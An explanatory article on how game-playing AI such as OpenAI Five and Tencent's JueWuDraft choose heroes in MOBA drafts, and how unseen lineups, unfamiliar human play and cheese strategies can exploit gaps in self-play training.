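# Hero drafting and cheese strategies against game-playing AI

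## What a draft, a cheese strategy and a self-trained player are

On 5 August 2018, OpenAI Five, a program that had learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself, played a team of strong human players before a live audience in San Francisco. The program won the first two games. The audience chose the program's characters for the third game, and the humans won (OpenAI, 2018).

Dota 2's characters are called heroes, and choosing them before the match is called the draft. Cheese is players' word for an odd strategy that tends to win if the opponent doesn't know how to counter it and lose if the opponent does. Both matter for programs that teach themselves a game, because such a program may beat champions and still have no practice against a particular set of heroes or a particular trick.

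### The games

Dota 2 is a multiplayer online battle arena game, or MOBA. Two teams of five play on a square map with their bases in opposite corners, and each player controls one hero. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the other team's base. Small computer-controlled soldiers march towards the enemy base throughout the game. Players collect gold from them and spend it on items that make their heroes stronger. A game lasts roughly 45 minutes, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the full technical account of OpenAI Five. Each team sees only the ground near its own units and buildings, so players spend much of the game guessing what the other side is doing. Honor of Kings, another MOBA that researchers often use, follows the same pattern.

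StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game, the genre from which MOBAs descend. Each player runs a whole economy and army, and everyone acts at once instead of taking turns. Workers gather resources, which players use to construct buildings that produce fighting units. Most of the map is also hidden, so players send units to explore it, which is called scouting. *TStarBots* (2018), which describes a program for StarCraft II, gives a typical example of what scouting can reveal. If many Zerglings (early fighters that take few resources to produce) are gathering near the enemy base, a rush is coming.

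### Picks and bans

In Dota 2's casual All Pick mode, each player picks a hero that nobody else has taken. Professionals use Captain's Mode, which *Draft-Analysis of the Ancients* (Summerville, Cook and Steenhuisen, 2016) describes in detail. Two captains alternate, and at each step a captain either picks a hero for their team or bans one for both teams. In the 2016 version, the draft had twenty steps: four bans, four picks, four bans, four picks, two bans and two picks. The team that picks second also picks last, which is an advantage because the opponent can't respond with another pick.

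*BPCoach* (2023), a study of drafting in the professional Honor of Kings league, describes a draft in which the team GK used early bans on Zhang Fei and Zhuge Liang, two heroes that its opponents, eStarPro, played especially well. GK had the final pick and used it on Nezha, who is strong against Marco Polo, a hero eStarPro had already chosen. Professionals prepare for drafts at length. Summerville and colleagues mention mock drafts against knowledgeable partners and handwritten "bibles" of drafting notes that players carry into the tournament booth.

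Captains need this preparation because a hero's worth depends on the other nine in the match, so they can't simply take the best one left. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Which Heroes to Pick?*, give the example of Anti-Mage, who drains an opponent's mana (the resource that heroes spend on their abilities). This hurts Medusa far more than most heroes because she needs her mana to stay alive, so players say that Anti-Mage counters her. A hero's worth also depends on teammates. In Honor of Kings, Ming Shiyin strengthens his allies' normal attacks, so he is worth more next to Hou Yi, a shooter who relies on them.

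Timing also matters in a draft, because core heroes need gold or experience before they become useful, while support heroes are useful early and less so later. A team of five cores would be short of both gold and experience early in the game, however strong each hero might be after forty minutes. An item's value also depends on the hero who carries it. *Off The Beaten Lane* (2017) gives the example of a hero who can attack up to five targets at once, for whom an item that adds damage is potentially five times as valuable.

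Summerville and colleagues found that teams picked or banned 93% of all heroes in the qualifiers for the year's main Dota 2 tournament. This suggests that heroes can't simply be ranked from best to worst, since teams following such a ranking would have neither picked nor banned most of them.

### Cheese

The term "cheese" comes from players, and its definition is imprecise. Lylirra's *In the Vernacular*, a glossary for newcomers published by StarCraft's studio, Blizzard, defines it as a straightforward, sometimes unconventional strategy that often commits everything, relies on surprise, and is easy to counter but deadly if the opponent does not scout it early. *Definitions cheese and all in*, a post on the players' site TL.net, is stricter and distinguishes cheese from an all-in. Cheese depends on secrecy and fails if the opponent sees it coming. An all-in puts every resource into one attack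 with no plan for afterwards, whether or not the opponent expects it.

The standard StarCraft example of a cheese strategy is the proxy barracks. A barracks produces infantry, and players normally build theirs in their own base. The cheesing player instead sends a worker across the map in the first minutes to build barracks beside the enemy base, where the opponent can't see them, so that the soldiers can attack almost as soon as they are produced. An opponent who has been investing in a larger economy has little to defend with and may lose immediately. If the opponent finds the barracks in time to prepare, the attacker is behind, with a poor economy and buildings in the wrong place.

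In Dota 2, a team can take a similar gamble in the draft by picking Meepo late, though not everyone would call this cheese. Meepo is a hero who splits into several clones, each with its own abilities, and WIN.gg's *These are the top 5 most annoying heroes* notes that he has many counters. A guide on Nordot adds that most players pick him last, so opponents cannot always counter him. He also has to get ahead early and build on the lead. If the other team delays his purchases, he becomes almost useless.

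A cheese strategy is a bet that the defender has overlooked something, according to a passage from Liquipedia, the players' encyclopedia, quoted in the forum thread *What defines cheese?* Some cheeses have a specific, well-known counter. Liquipedia's *PartinG's "Adios Amigo" Cannon Rush (vs. Zerg)* describes an early attack on the Zerg, one of the game's three factions, and warns that it is completely ineffective if the Zerg player's first building is a Spawning Pool. A failed attempt usually sets the attacker back, but it does not always end the game at once. Blizzard's *Midgame Moves* advises players to plan beforehand how they will return to normal play, since the attack may have killed many workers even though the defender survived.

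To illustrate the bet with invented numbers, suppose a cheese wins 90% of games against an unready defender and 20% against a ready one, while ordinary play wins 50%. If p is the chance that the defender is unready, the cheese wins with probability 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p), which beats ordinary play only when p is above 3/7, or about 43%. Between humans, p drops quickly because a player who has lost to hidden barracks will look for them in the next game. Against a program, p drops only if the program is still learning.

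### Policies and self-play

A policy is the rule a player uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Berner and colleagues define it as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions. OpenAI Five's policy was a neural network with about 159 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. The network received an observation every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second, and the program drew an action at random according to the network's output probabilities. Five copies of the network ran at once, one for each hero.

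Training adjusts the parameters so that actions that led to reward become more likely. In self-play, the program trains against copies of itself. OpenAI Five began with random parameters and used no records of human games. OpenAI (2018) wrote in its June announcement of the program that the heroes walked aimlessly around the map in the first games, but were using basic human strategies after several days of training. The newest version played itself in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20%. The games against older versions were meant to prevent what the developers called strategy collapse, in which a program loses its ability to handle most opponents because it only has to beat its most recent version.

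So the program's experience consists of what it and its earlier versions happened to try in the situations the developers set up. For example, if no version ever hid a barracks, the program never had to find a hidden one.

A frozen policy no longer learns while people or other programs play against it. It can still respond to what its opponent does during a game, because its input is the history of that game. But it applies the same rule in every game and keeps no information from earlier ones, so a trick that worked once has the same chance of working the next time.

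That makes it possible to look for a best response, the strategy that scores highest against a fixed opponent. If u(σ, π) is the average score of strategy σ against the frozen policy π, a best response is any σ that makes u(σ, π) as large as possible. For example, if a rock, paper, scissors player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, the best response is to throw paper every time. It wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and draws the rest, for an average gain of 0.25 points a round. The player's exploitability is the amount by which this gain exceeds the zero that perfect play would give. Always throwing paper is a bad strategy in general, since anyone who notices it can switch to scissors, but a best response only has to do well against one opponent. A cheese strategy can succeed in the same way.

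### Three cases to keep apart

A program can lose to strange heroes or tactics for at least three reasons. Suppose a program has trained for a year on a MOBA with a pool of 20 heroes and random teams in every game.

An unseen lineup is a set of heroes for one side that never occurred in training. Suppose a program trained with 20 heroes, and match organisers allow a 21st, a ferryman who carries his allies across rivers. If the opponents pick him, the program will be playing its first game against a team that can cross rivers. A lineup of five familiar heroes is also unseen if those five never appeared on the same side in training.

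A program with a weak lineup might lose even if it has practiced enough to play those heroes as well as anybody could. Suppose its opponents choose its heroes and give it the five slowest starters in the pool. It has played that team thousands of times and lost most of those games, because a balanced team wins before the slow heroes get going.

Human play can be unfamiliar to the program whatever the lineup. For example, both teams may have ordinary heroes that the program has trained with extensively, but the humans refuse to fight. They walk around the edge of the map, attack undefended buildings and run away when anyone approaches. No copy of the program behaved like that in training, so it never learned when to chase and when to stay and defend its base.

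Experiments can in principle distinguish these causes. If the two sides swap teams and the same five heroes keep losing, the lineup is weak. If the lineups stay the same and the problem disappears when the humans play normally, the cause was unfamiliar play. If the program recovers after some practice with the new heroes, the cause was probably inexperience with the lineup. Real games are harder to interpret because a new hero may also be strong, and it makes its team behave in new ways.

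A loss with an unseen lineup is evidence that the program's skill does not extend beyond the heroes it practised with, whereas a loss with a weak lineup may only mean that the humans had better heroes. OpenAI had published the pool of 18 heroes for the August 2018 match, and the program already supported all of them, so the audience could not give it a new one.

### How many lineups there are

How likely a lineup is to be unseen depends partly on plain counting. Write C(n,5) for the number of ways to choose five heroes from n when the order does not matter. One team can then have any of C(n,5) lineups. Five heroes are now gone, which leaves the other team C(n−5,5). The number of matchups, meaning pairs of opposing lineups, is

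C(n,5) × C(n−5,5).

With 17 heroes, the pool of the final OpenAI Five, there are 6,188 × 792 = 4,900,896 possible matchups. Chen and colleagues give the same figure, though they call all ten heroes together a "lineup" rather than a matchup. They also count the 102 heroes that Honor of Kings had in 2020. Dota 2 itself had 115 heroes in August 2018, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's bot handily beat a team of professional Dota players*.

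OpenAI said in June 2018 that its program played 180 years' worth of games against itself every day, which is about 2.1 million games a day at 45 minutes each. The last column shows how long it would take at that rate to play every matchup exactly once.

| Heroes in the pool | Lineups for one side | Matchups | Time to play each matchup once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 6,188 | 4,900,896 | about 2 days |
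| 18 | 8,568 | about 11 million | about 5 days |
| 40 | 658,008 | about 2 × 10^11 | about 280 years |
| 102 | about 83 million | about 5 × 10^15 | about 7 million years |
| 115 | about 153 million | about 2 × 10^16 | about 24 million years |

Random draws repeat, so the real times are longer. For 17 heroes, seeing every matchup by chance would take about sixteen times as long as it would without repeats, or roughly five weeks, and OpenAI Five trained for ten months. If the developers draw teams at random from a pool that small, hardly any lineup stays unseen for long.

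The full roster of 115 heroes allows 153 million lineups. Each game includes two of them, the program's own and its opponent's, so at 2.1 million games a day, again without repeats, the program could get through every lineup in a little over five weeks. But by then it would have played about four in every billion of the possible matchups between lineups.

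## How a program chooses its heroes

OpenAI Five never practised drafting. In each training game, the developers drew five heroes at random from the pool for each side, and the policy learned to play whichever heroes it was given. Berner and colleagues write that they could probably have trained a second program to draft, but they didn't need one because OpenAI Five already had an output that could be used to evaluate a finished draft.

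### A prediction for every matchup

That output was a win-probability predictor, which estimates the chance of winning from the current state of the game. OpenAI added it in late June 2018, at first only to inspect the program's inner workings. A diagram of the network from that August shows it alongside the outputs that choose actions (OpenAI, 2018).

The predictor has to learn from results, and a game has only one result, which arrives at the end. This was awkward because the training system cut games into pieces of about 30 seconds. A 45-minute game makes about 90 pieces, and only the last one contains a win or a loss. Berner and colleagues therefore gave the predictor a different target depending on the piece:

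- 1, if the piece ends the game and the team won;
- 0, if the piece ends the game and the team lost;
- the predictor's own estimate at the end of the piece, in all other cases.

Early in training, the predictor can only learn about a game's final moments, for example that a team with five enemies inside its base usually loses. Once its estimates for those moments are low, they become the training targets for the pieces of the game just before, and the process repeats backwards. After enough games, the information reaches the estimates for the opening seconds.

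In the opening seconds, before any fighting, games differ mainly in which heroes are on each side, so the network's estimate of its win probability at that moment is an estimate of the matchup. OpenAI's developers realised that they could get this estimate without playing the game. They made up the observation that the network would receive at the start of a game with a given set of ten heroes, and read off the win probability. They did this for every matchup in the 18-hero pool of August 2018, and the drafting system took them a week to build. For the 17 heroes of the final version in 2019, they again stored a prediction for every matchup, taken from the first few frames.

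### Searching the draft backwards

The stored table rates finished drafts, but a captain has to choose the first hero when most of the places are still empty. OpenAI's drafting program solves this with minimax search, which works backwards from the end. Write V(d) for the value of a partly finished draft d. Then V(d) is

- the win probability in the table, if d already has all ten heroes;
- the largest value that the program can reach with one more pick, if the program picks next;
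- the smallest value that the opponents can reach with one more pick, if they pick next.

The search starts with drafts that lack only one hero, where it looks up every possible last pick in the table. It uses those values to work out the drafts that lack two heroes, and so on back to the empty draft. The order in which a team picked its heroes doesn't matter once the game starts, so the search can compute a value once and reuse it for every order that leads to the same two teams. This saves a lot of work, because each matchup can be reached by 14,400 of the roughly 70 billion ways to make ten picks from 17 heroes.

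If the table is right, the program can count on at least V of the empty draft, whatever the opponents do. V already assumes that the program will pick well, so its own picks don't change the number. Only a mistake by the opponents can raise it.

Berner and colleagues show this in the draft for the first game against OG, the reigning world champions, in April 2019. OpenAI Five's estimate of its chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after the humans' first pick, and rose further after their second and third. Their last two picks did not change it, so according to the table no other hero would have been better.

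One of those two picks was Riki, and Berner and colleagues note that humans play Riki very differently from OpenAI Five. So the unchanged number shows that Riki was the right pick for a team of five copies of OpenAI Five, but the table doesn't show whether he was the right pick for OG.

### Sniper, Earthshaker and the Radiant side

The developers could also use the table to see which heroes the program did well with. Sniper had a high value, and human players also rate him highly within this pool. Earthshaker had a low value, which goes against ordinary human knowledge of the game but correctly described how he did when the program played him. His best-known ability, Fissure, raises a long ridge of rock that other units can't walk through, so a player can use it to cut off an enemy's escape or, with a bad angle, trap a teammate. Berner and colleagues report that the program had trouble with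 the geometry of Fissure, which made Earthshaker worse than other heroes in its training games.

The two sides of the Dota 2 map, Radiant and Dire, aren't perfect mirror images. Before any pick, the table gave the Radiant team a 54% chance of winning if it picked first and 53% if it picked second. Dota players also believe that Radiant has a small advantage, though Berner and colleagues warn that the figure probably depends on which heroes are available. Taken at face value, these numbers mean that picking first is worth about one percentage point and playing as Radiant about seven, since a Dire team that picks first would have a 47% chance.

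The table and human opinion could differ by much more than this. After the draft for the first game in August 2018, OpenAI Five estimated its chance of winning at 95%, while human observers thought the matchup was about even. The program won, but one win is weak evidence for its estimate, since it would have won about half the time if the observers had been right.

### Larger hero pools

A pool of 40 heroes allows 43,586 times as many matchups as a pool of 17. If filling in the table for 17 heroes took an hour, the table for 40 would take about five years at the same speed, and the table for all 102 Honor of Kings heroes would take about 125,000 years.

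*Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes Tencent's 40-hero program for its game Honor of Kings and calls complete search computationally intractable at this size. That may be a little too strong for 40 heroes. At four bytes per prediction, the table would take up about 850 gigabytes, which fits on a disk, and a small enough predictor might fill it in reasonable time. But the table for 102 heroes would need over 20 million gigabytes. The developers would also have to refill it whenever they improved the playing program, because the predictions depend on how the program plays.

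Tencent's researchers instead used Monte Carlo tree search, which examines only a small part of the possible drafts, mostly the promising ones. *The Art of Drafting* (2018) had already applied this method in a program called DraftArtist. To judge a pick, DraftArtist repeatedly completes the rest of the draft at random and averages how good the resulting teams are. The average takes many repetitions to stabilize, and it is a rough guide because real opponents don't pick at random.

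Tencent replaced most of the random completions with a value network, a neural network that directly estimates how well a partly finished draft will turn out. The researchers first had their finished playing program play 30 million games against itself, and used the results to train a win-rate predictor that estimates a win probability from the ten heroes in a game. Then they simulated 10 million drafts between search-based drafters and used the predictor to score the final teams. Each draft provided ten training examples, one for each pick, all labeled with the same final score. They trained the value network on these 100 million examples.

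Chen and colleagues extended the method in a program called JueWuDraft, adding a policy network that estimates which picks are worth exploring. To choose a hero, the search starts from the current draft and repeats the following loop thousands of times.

1. From the current draft, follow the pick with the highest score, then the highest-scoring reply, and so on until reaching a draft that the search has not examined before.
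2. Ask the value network how good that draft is, or the win-rate predictor if the draft is complete.
3. Ask the policy network which picks look promising from there, and add them to the tree.
4. Add the result to the running average of every pick on the path.

Leaving out a term that keeps parallel searches from all following the same path, the score of a pick is

Q + c × P × √N / n.

Q is the pick's average result so far, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). P is the policy network's rating of the pick, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all the picks available at that point, and c is a constant, which Chen and colleagues set to 1. The second part of the formula is a bonus for picks the search has rarely tried. Suppose only two heroes are available and P is 0.5 for both. The search has tried one of them 100 times with an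 average of 0.10 and the other 4 times with an average of 0.05. Their scores are about 0.15 and 1.32, so the search tries the second hero next. That hero has done slightly worse so far, but four tries are too few to rule it out. Its bonus shrinks as the search tries it more, so if it keeps doing worse, the search goes back to the first hero.

The more often the search tries a pick, the more likely the program is to choose it. JueWuDraft runs about 16,000 of these search loops in one second, while human players have about 30 seconds for a pick. When Chen and colleagues added the components one at a time, the value network improved only slightly on plain tree search, and the policy network helped more.

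The drafting program also took little computation to train compared with a program that plays the game. For single drafts, training took about two hours on 2,400 processor cores and one graphics card.

### Series in which heroes cannot be reused

Professional Honor of Kings teams usually play a best-of-three or best-of-five series, and a team may not pick a hero it has already used in the series, though its opponents still can. A team that picks a strong hero in the first game therefore has to play the later games without it. A series also has far more possible drafts than a single game. With 102 heroes, three games can produce more than 10^46 combinations of lineups.

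Chen and colleagues treat the whole series as one long draft. They convert each game's predicted win probability p into a score z = 2(p − 0.5), so that an even game scores 0, and train the value network to predict the sum of the scores for the current game and all later ones. In one of their simulated series, JueWuDraft's predicted chances of winning the three games were 56.3%, 71.8% and 65.1%, which give scores of 0.126, 0.436 and 0.302. The target for its picks in the first game is the sum of all three scores, 0.864, and the target in the last game is 0.302.

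In that series, JueWuDraft's opponent always picked the available hero with the highest win rate. JueWuDraft picked Chengjisihan (Genghis Khan) first, although Liu Bei had the highest average win rate of all heroes and might have given it a better chance in the first game. Its chances were better in the second and third games.

A team only needs to win most of the games in a series, so, as Chen and colleagues admit, adding up the scores isn't quite the right goal. For example, a team might be able to have a 60% chance in each of three games, or save its best heroes to have a 90% chance in two and no chance in the third. The probabilities add up to 1.8 either way, but the chance of winning at least two games is 64.8% with the even plan and 81% with the uneven one. The researchers tried to train for the chance of winning the series, but the training did not converge.

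League of Legends, another MOBA, has recently gone further in its professional matches by adopting fearless draft. According to Spilled.gg's *Riot Games will keep Fearless Draft for League of Legends esports*, neither team may pick a champion (hero) that either side has already played in the series, while bans reset every game. Riot, the game's publisher, has kept the format for 2026 after its first full year. By the fifth game, 40 champions are unavailable to both sides, whereas an Honor of Kings team would have lost only the 20 it had used itself. Each pick also acts as a ban for the rest of the series, so a team might pick a champion it plays only moderately well to deny it to an opponent who needs it in a later game. JueWuDraft's search could in principle find such picks if its developers changed the list of legal moves and retrained the networks.

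### How the drafting programs did in tests

In the 40-hero paper, Tencent's researchers ran 1,000 matches for each pair of drafting methods. Their search won 86% of matches against a drafter that picked at random and 68% against one that always took the available hero with the highest win rate.

Chen and colleagues tested JueWuDraft more widely, with 95 heroes and two win-rate predictors. They trained one predictor on 30 million games that Tencent's program played against itself, and the other on 30 million games that human players in the top 5% played against each other in the first ten days of August 2020. The table gives JueWuDraft's average predicted win rate over 1,000 simulated drafts or series against each opponent.

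| JueWuDraft's opponent | Source of the predictor's games | Single game | Three games | Five games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random picks | Self-play | 98.3% | 98.1% | 97.0% |
| Highest win rate | Self-play | 67.9% | 67.7% | 64.4% |
| DraftArtist | Self-play | 54.8% | 58.0% | 60.1% |
| Random picks | Humans | 75.6% | 73.9% | 71.2% |
| Highest win rate | Humans | 60.0% | 64.2% | 62.6% |
| DraftArtist | Humans | 52.5% | 55.8% | 54.7% |

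Planning for the whole series accounts for a small part of JueWuDraft's advantage. Its win rate was between 51.6% and 52.8% against a version of itself without that feature.

These percentages come from the win-rate predictor, not from games anyone played, and JueWuDraft was trained to get high numbers from that same predictor. So the results are good evidence that the search finds lineups the predictor rates highly. If the predictor is wrong about a hero, JueWuDraft will make the same mistake and the test will count it as a success. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) credits Tencent's system with "effectively addressing the challenges of hero selection", which seems generous to me given tests like these, especially as JueWuDraft can't handle bans.

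A random draft almost always loses with the self-play predictor, but wins about one in four games with the human predictor. Chen and colleagues found the same contrast in the average win rates of individual heroes, which ranged from 26.4% to 81.9% in the self-play games but only from 41.4% to 55.4% in the human games. Their explanation is that the self-play games all come from similar policies, which widens the gaps between heroes, while differences among human players blur the effect of the lineup. Some of the heroes at the bottom of the self-play list may also be good heroes that the program had not learned to use, like Earthshaker.

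In *Using SHAP to visualize Pre-Match Outcome Prediction in Dota 2*, Losada-Rodríguez, Castillo and colleagues (2025) report predicting the winner of a Dota 2 match with 98% accuracy from the heroes alone, using 4,500 matches. The human figures make this hard to believe. If even a random draft leaves a team with a one-in-four chance of winning, ordinary drafts can't decide nearly every game, although this compares two different MOBAs. Accuracy that high often means that information about the test matches has leaked into the training data.

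In other recent work, *Learning Team Synergy from Team Composition with a Siamese Transformer* (Ye, Mayo and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that runs each team through the same network, which models how teammates affect one another, and then compares the results. The paper reports better predictions than simpler networks on several datasets.

A single strength rating per team can't represent counters, as in rock, paper, scissors, where each option beats one of the others. *Online Learning of Counter Categories and Ratings in PvP Games* (2025) describes a method that predicts results from ratings, then sorts teams into categories by how far the actual results differ from the predictions. It can also estimate the strength of team combinations that never appeared in the data. The method is meant to update its ratings and categories after every match, the way chess ratings are updated.

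### Heroes as the program plays them

A better predictor or a deeper search still leaves the problem that Riki and Earthshaker raised. An invented game shows how much it can matter. Each side picks one hero from A, B and C, and the two sides can't have the same hero. The program picks first, and its table contains these chances of winning:

| Program's hero | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
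| A | – | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.40 | – | 0.55 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.45 | – |

If the program picks A, the best reply is C, which leaves the program with 0.40. If it picks B, the best reply is A, which also leaves it with 0.40. If it picks C, the best reply is B, which leaves it with 0.45, so the search picks C.

Suppose people play B 15 points better than the program does. If the program picks C and a person replies with B, the program's real chance of winning is 0.30. Picking A would have given it 0.40, because A now has 0.45 against a person's B but still 0.40 against C, so the person would reply with C. Picking B would also have given it 0.40, because the person couldn't then play B. The search therefore chose the worst of the three heroes, even though it calculated correctly.

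The table measures how strong heroes are when the program plays both sides. A person therefore gains by drafting a hero whose strength the program has not discovered. The program will rate that hero too low, so it won't pick the hero or avoid picks that are weak against it. The person may also gain during the game. If no copy of OpenAI Five ever placed Earthshaker's Fissure well, then OpenAI Five had little practice against a well-placed Fissure, even though Earthshaker was in thousands of its training games.

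The error can also favour the program. If it plays a hero better than people do, its real chances with that hero are higher than the table indicates.

Chen and colleagues list this gap between the program and its human opponents as one of the limitations of their work. They add that human teams differ in style, so a single predictor can't fit them all. There are far fewer games between the program and people than self-play games, which makes it hard to close this gap by training the predictor on them. Tencent's public test in May 2020 produced 642,047 games, about 2% of the number the self-play predictor learned from, and people won so few that there was little to learn about which heroes work against the program.

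Research on drafting for human players has paid more attention to who is playing. *DraftRec* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) recommends heroes based on each player's preferences and the interactions between players. *Robust Player-Conditional Champion Ranking for League of Legends* (2026) scores a champion separately for its general strength, its fit with the player's style and the player's experience with it. A program that drafts against people would need something similar for its opponents. It could also use a forecast of their likely picks, such as the one in *Modeling Strategic Drafting in Esports*, which predicts bans and picks in professional Dota 2 from 2,295 matches. Minimax search instead assumes that opponents will pick whatever the program's table rates best.

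Human captains already use this kind of knowledge when they ban. *When the Rule-Maker Runs the World Championship* (2026) finds that the more often a team in the League of Legends world championship had picked a champion beforehand, the more likely its opponents were to ban it. When the champion's share of picks was ten percentage points higher, the chance of a ban was about 4.4 points higher.

Suppose the program in the invented game may ban one hero before it picks. According to its table, banning B and then picking C is worth 0.60, the same as banning C and then picking A, so it has no reason to prefer either plan. Against people who play B well, the first plan is still worth 0.60, but the second is worth only 0.45.

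## How well a trained player handles lineups it has not practised

OpenAI's developers used random teams in training because human opponents might choose any heroes in the pool. Berner and colleagues say the variety may also have kept the program from settling too early on one way of playing. At 2.1 million games a day, each lineup from a pool of 17 heroes comes up about 680 times. With a pool of 100 or more heroes, a program would start many real matches with a lineup it had never played.

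### What random teams cover

Suppose a program trained with Dota 2's full roster of 115 heroes, with ten different heroes drawn at random for each game. The table shows how often parts of a lineup would come up at the same rate of 2.1 million games a day.

| Part of a lineup | Share of games | How often |
|---|---|---|
| One particular hero | 8.7% | about 183,000 times a day |
| Two particular heroes on opposing teams | 0.38% | about 8,000 times a day |
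| Two particular heroes on the same team | 0.31% | about 6,400 times a day |
| Three particular heroes on the same team | 0.008% | about 170 times a day |
| Four particular heroes on the same team | 0.00014% | about 3 times a day |
| A complete lineup | 0.0000013% | about once every five weeks |

After a day of training, a policy playing a lineup for the first time has usually played games with every pair of heroes in it thousands of times. Many of the interactions that players talk about involve just two heroes, such as Anti-Mage's advantage over Medusa. The policy can learn these from any game that includes both heroes, and it only has to infer what four or five heroes do together.

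Suppose one hero pulls enemies into a small area, a second holds them there, a third needs several seconds to cast a spell on the area, and the other two keep the third alive. A program might play each of these heroes well and still underrate the team, because the plan works only with all five. A neural network uses the same parameters for every lineup, so what it learns from one changes how it plays the others. This lets it infer how to play a lineup it has not practised, but the inference may be wrong.

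OpenAI's developers also varied the heroes themselves, changing starting gold, armour, movement speed and other values a little from game to game. In real matches the program always bought the same items for each hero, but in training the developers swapped, added or removed some so that it would face opponents with different items. Berner and colleagues admit that randomly chosen items tend to make a team weaker, so the program mostly encountered the alternatives used badly.

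### Heroes missing from training

A hero the program has never trained with is a harder problem than a new combination of known heroes. Networks often represent each hero by a list of learned numbers. Training adjusts that list only in games where the hero appears, so the list for a new hero holds its arbitrary starting values. Take the ferryman from the earlier example, who carries his allies across rivers. The program can observe his position and health, but it has never learned what his abilities do. It might still defend itself reasonably when he attacks, but if it has to play him, it won't have learned when to use the ferry.

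OpenAI's developers faced a similar problem when they compared old and new copies of their program. They updated the old copies' code to play the current game, including heroes added since those copies had trained. Berner and colleagues write that the newer copies had an inherent advantage because they had trained on the version being played, but don't say how large that advantage was.

How hard it is to handle an unpractised lineup also depends on the game. Most Dota 2 heroes have abilities that no other hero has. In Pokémon, where players battle with teams of creatures, many creatures share the same moves, so a policy that represents a Pokémon by its moves, items and abilities may already have learned a good deal about one that never appeared in its training.

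### OpenAI's experiment with larger pools

To measure how much a larger hero pool slows training, Berner and colleagues trained separate agents with pools of different sizes, up to 80 heroes. Each agent trained with random teams from its own pool. The researchers compared how quickly the agents reached given skill ratings in test games that used only the five heroes of the smallest pool, which all the agents had trained with.

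The 80-hero agent learned at about 0.8 times the speed of an agent with 17 heroes. Berner and colleagues call this 20% slower and suggest that a full training run with 80 heroes would take about 20% longer. Learning at 0.8 times the speed would actually take 25% longer, but either increase is small for nearly five times as many heroes.

The experiment covers only early training, when agents are still learning skills useful with any hero, such as fighting and collecting gold. Berner and colleagues say the slowdown might get worse later. The five-hero agent is also a poor baseline because it played very badly for a long stretch at the start, and nobody investigated why in detail.

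The researchers may have tested an unseen lineup by accident, although no agent had to play a hero from outside its pool. A pool of 80 heroes allows about 24 million lineups, and the test games used only one. Even at 2.1 million games a day, that lineup would come up in training only about once every six days. The 80-hero agent had therefore probably practised it very little, if at all, and it still did fairly well. This is indirect evidence that a policy can handle new combinations of known heroes, at least at a low level of skill.

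Tencent's *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a less favourable account. It reports that when OpenAI tried to expand its pool to 25 heroes, training became unacceptably slow and the program played worse, even with thousands of graphics processors. Both accounts can be true if extra heroes slow progress only late in training, when further improvement depends on the details of each hero.

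### Tencent's curriculum for 40 heroes

Tencent's own experiments also suggest that adding heroes lengthens training. With random teams from a pool of 20 heroes, its program took 192 hours to converge, the point at which its rating stopped improving much. With 40 heroes, it had not converged after 480 hours and was 400 Elo points below the researchers' target. Elo is a rating system from chess, and a player who is 400 points behind should win about one game in eleven.

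The researchers' solution was a curriculum, in which training starts with easy tasks and moves on to harder ones. It has three phases.

1. Train teachers on fixed lineups. The researchers divided the 40 heroes into four groups of ten, and each group into two teams of five. They used records of human games to find teams with about equal chances against each other. A separate network, the teacher, then trained on each group by self-play, always with the same two teams.
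2. Distil the teachers into one student. A larger network plays the teachers' matchups and learns to imitate them. Training reduces the difference between the student's action probabilities and the teacher's, and also between their estimates of how the game is going. The student makes the moves itself, so it also learns what the teacher would do in situations that only arise because of the student's mistakes.
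3. Train the student on random lineups. It continues with self-play, now with teams drawn from all 40 heroes.

After the second phase, the student has practised only eight of the 658,008 possible lineups. It can play every hero, but each in only one team.

| Heroes | Method | Teachers | Distillation | Random lineups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Random from the start | – | – | 192 hours | 192 hours |
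| 20 | Curriculum | 72 hours | 48 hours | 24 hours | 144 hours |
| 40 | Random from the start | – | – | over 480 hours | over 480 hours |
| 40 | Curriculum | 144 hours | 48 hours | 144 hours | 336 hours |

The last phase of training took six times as long with 40 heroes as with 20, while the number of possible lineups grew 42-fold and the number of possible matchups about 4,600-fold. Much of what the program learned from one lineup must therefore have carried over to others.

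The curriculum probably helps partly because it gives each hero more practice in stable conditions. When teams are drawn at random from 40 heroes, a hero appears in a quarter of the games and nearly always with different teammates. With fixed teams, it appears in every game of its group, and the program can learn the hero's abilities before having to learn how they combine with those of all the other heroes.

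OpenAI found by accident that the order of training can matter. When its developers retrained the program with all the final items available from the start, an item called Divine Rapier made the program's skill decline. A hero carrying the item drops it on dying, and an enemy can pick it up. In the original run, the developers had added the item later and saw no such decline.

Tencent's researchers also ran an ablation, a test that removes one component and keeps everything else the same. Without the curriculum, the 40-hero program was weaker after the same training time on the same hardware. The comparison program had neither teachers nor distillation, so the test doesn't show which part of the curriculum mattered most. It is also weak evidence about how the program handles unseen lineups. The finished program later beat professional teams, but it had trained with every hero they could pick.

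### Benchmarks with changing teams

*Honor of Kings Arena* (2022) provides a benchmark (a standard test for comparing methods) for one-on-one duels, in which an agent can control any of 20 heroes. The paper distinguishes between playing different heroes and playing against different opponents, and its first experiments illustrate the difficulty of both. An agent may learn to play its own hero very well against one opponent but be unable to counter another. Since duels involve no teammates, the benchmark tests how well an agent handles new heroes and opponents, but not new combinations of teammates.

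*SMACv2* (2022) tests combinations of units in small StarCraft II battles where agents have to cooperate. In the benchmark's first version, each scenario had the same units and starting positions every time, so agents could do well by memorising it. SMACv2 draws both at random. It also gives each type of unit its true attack range, whereas all units previously had the same one. The battles range from 5 units a side to 20 against 23.

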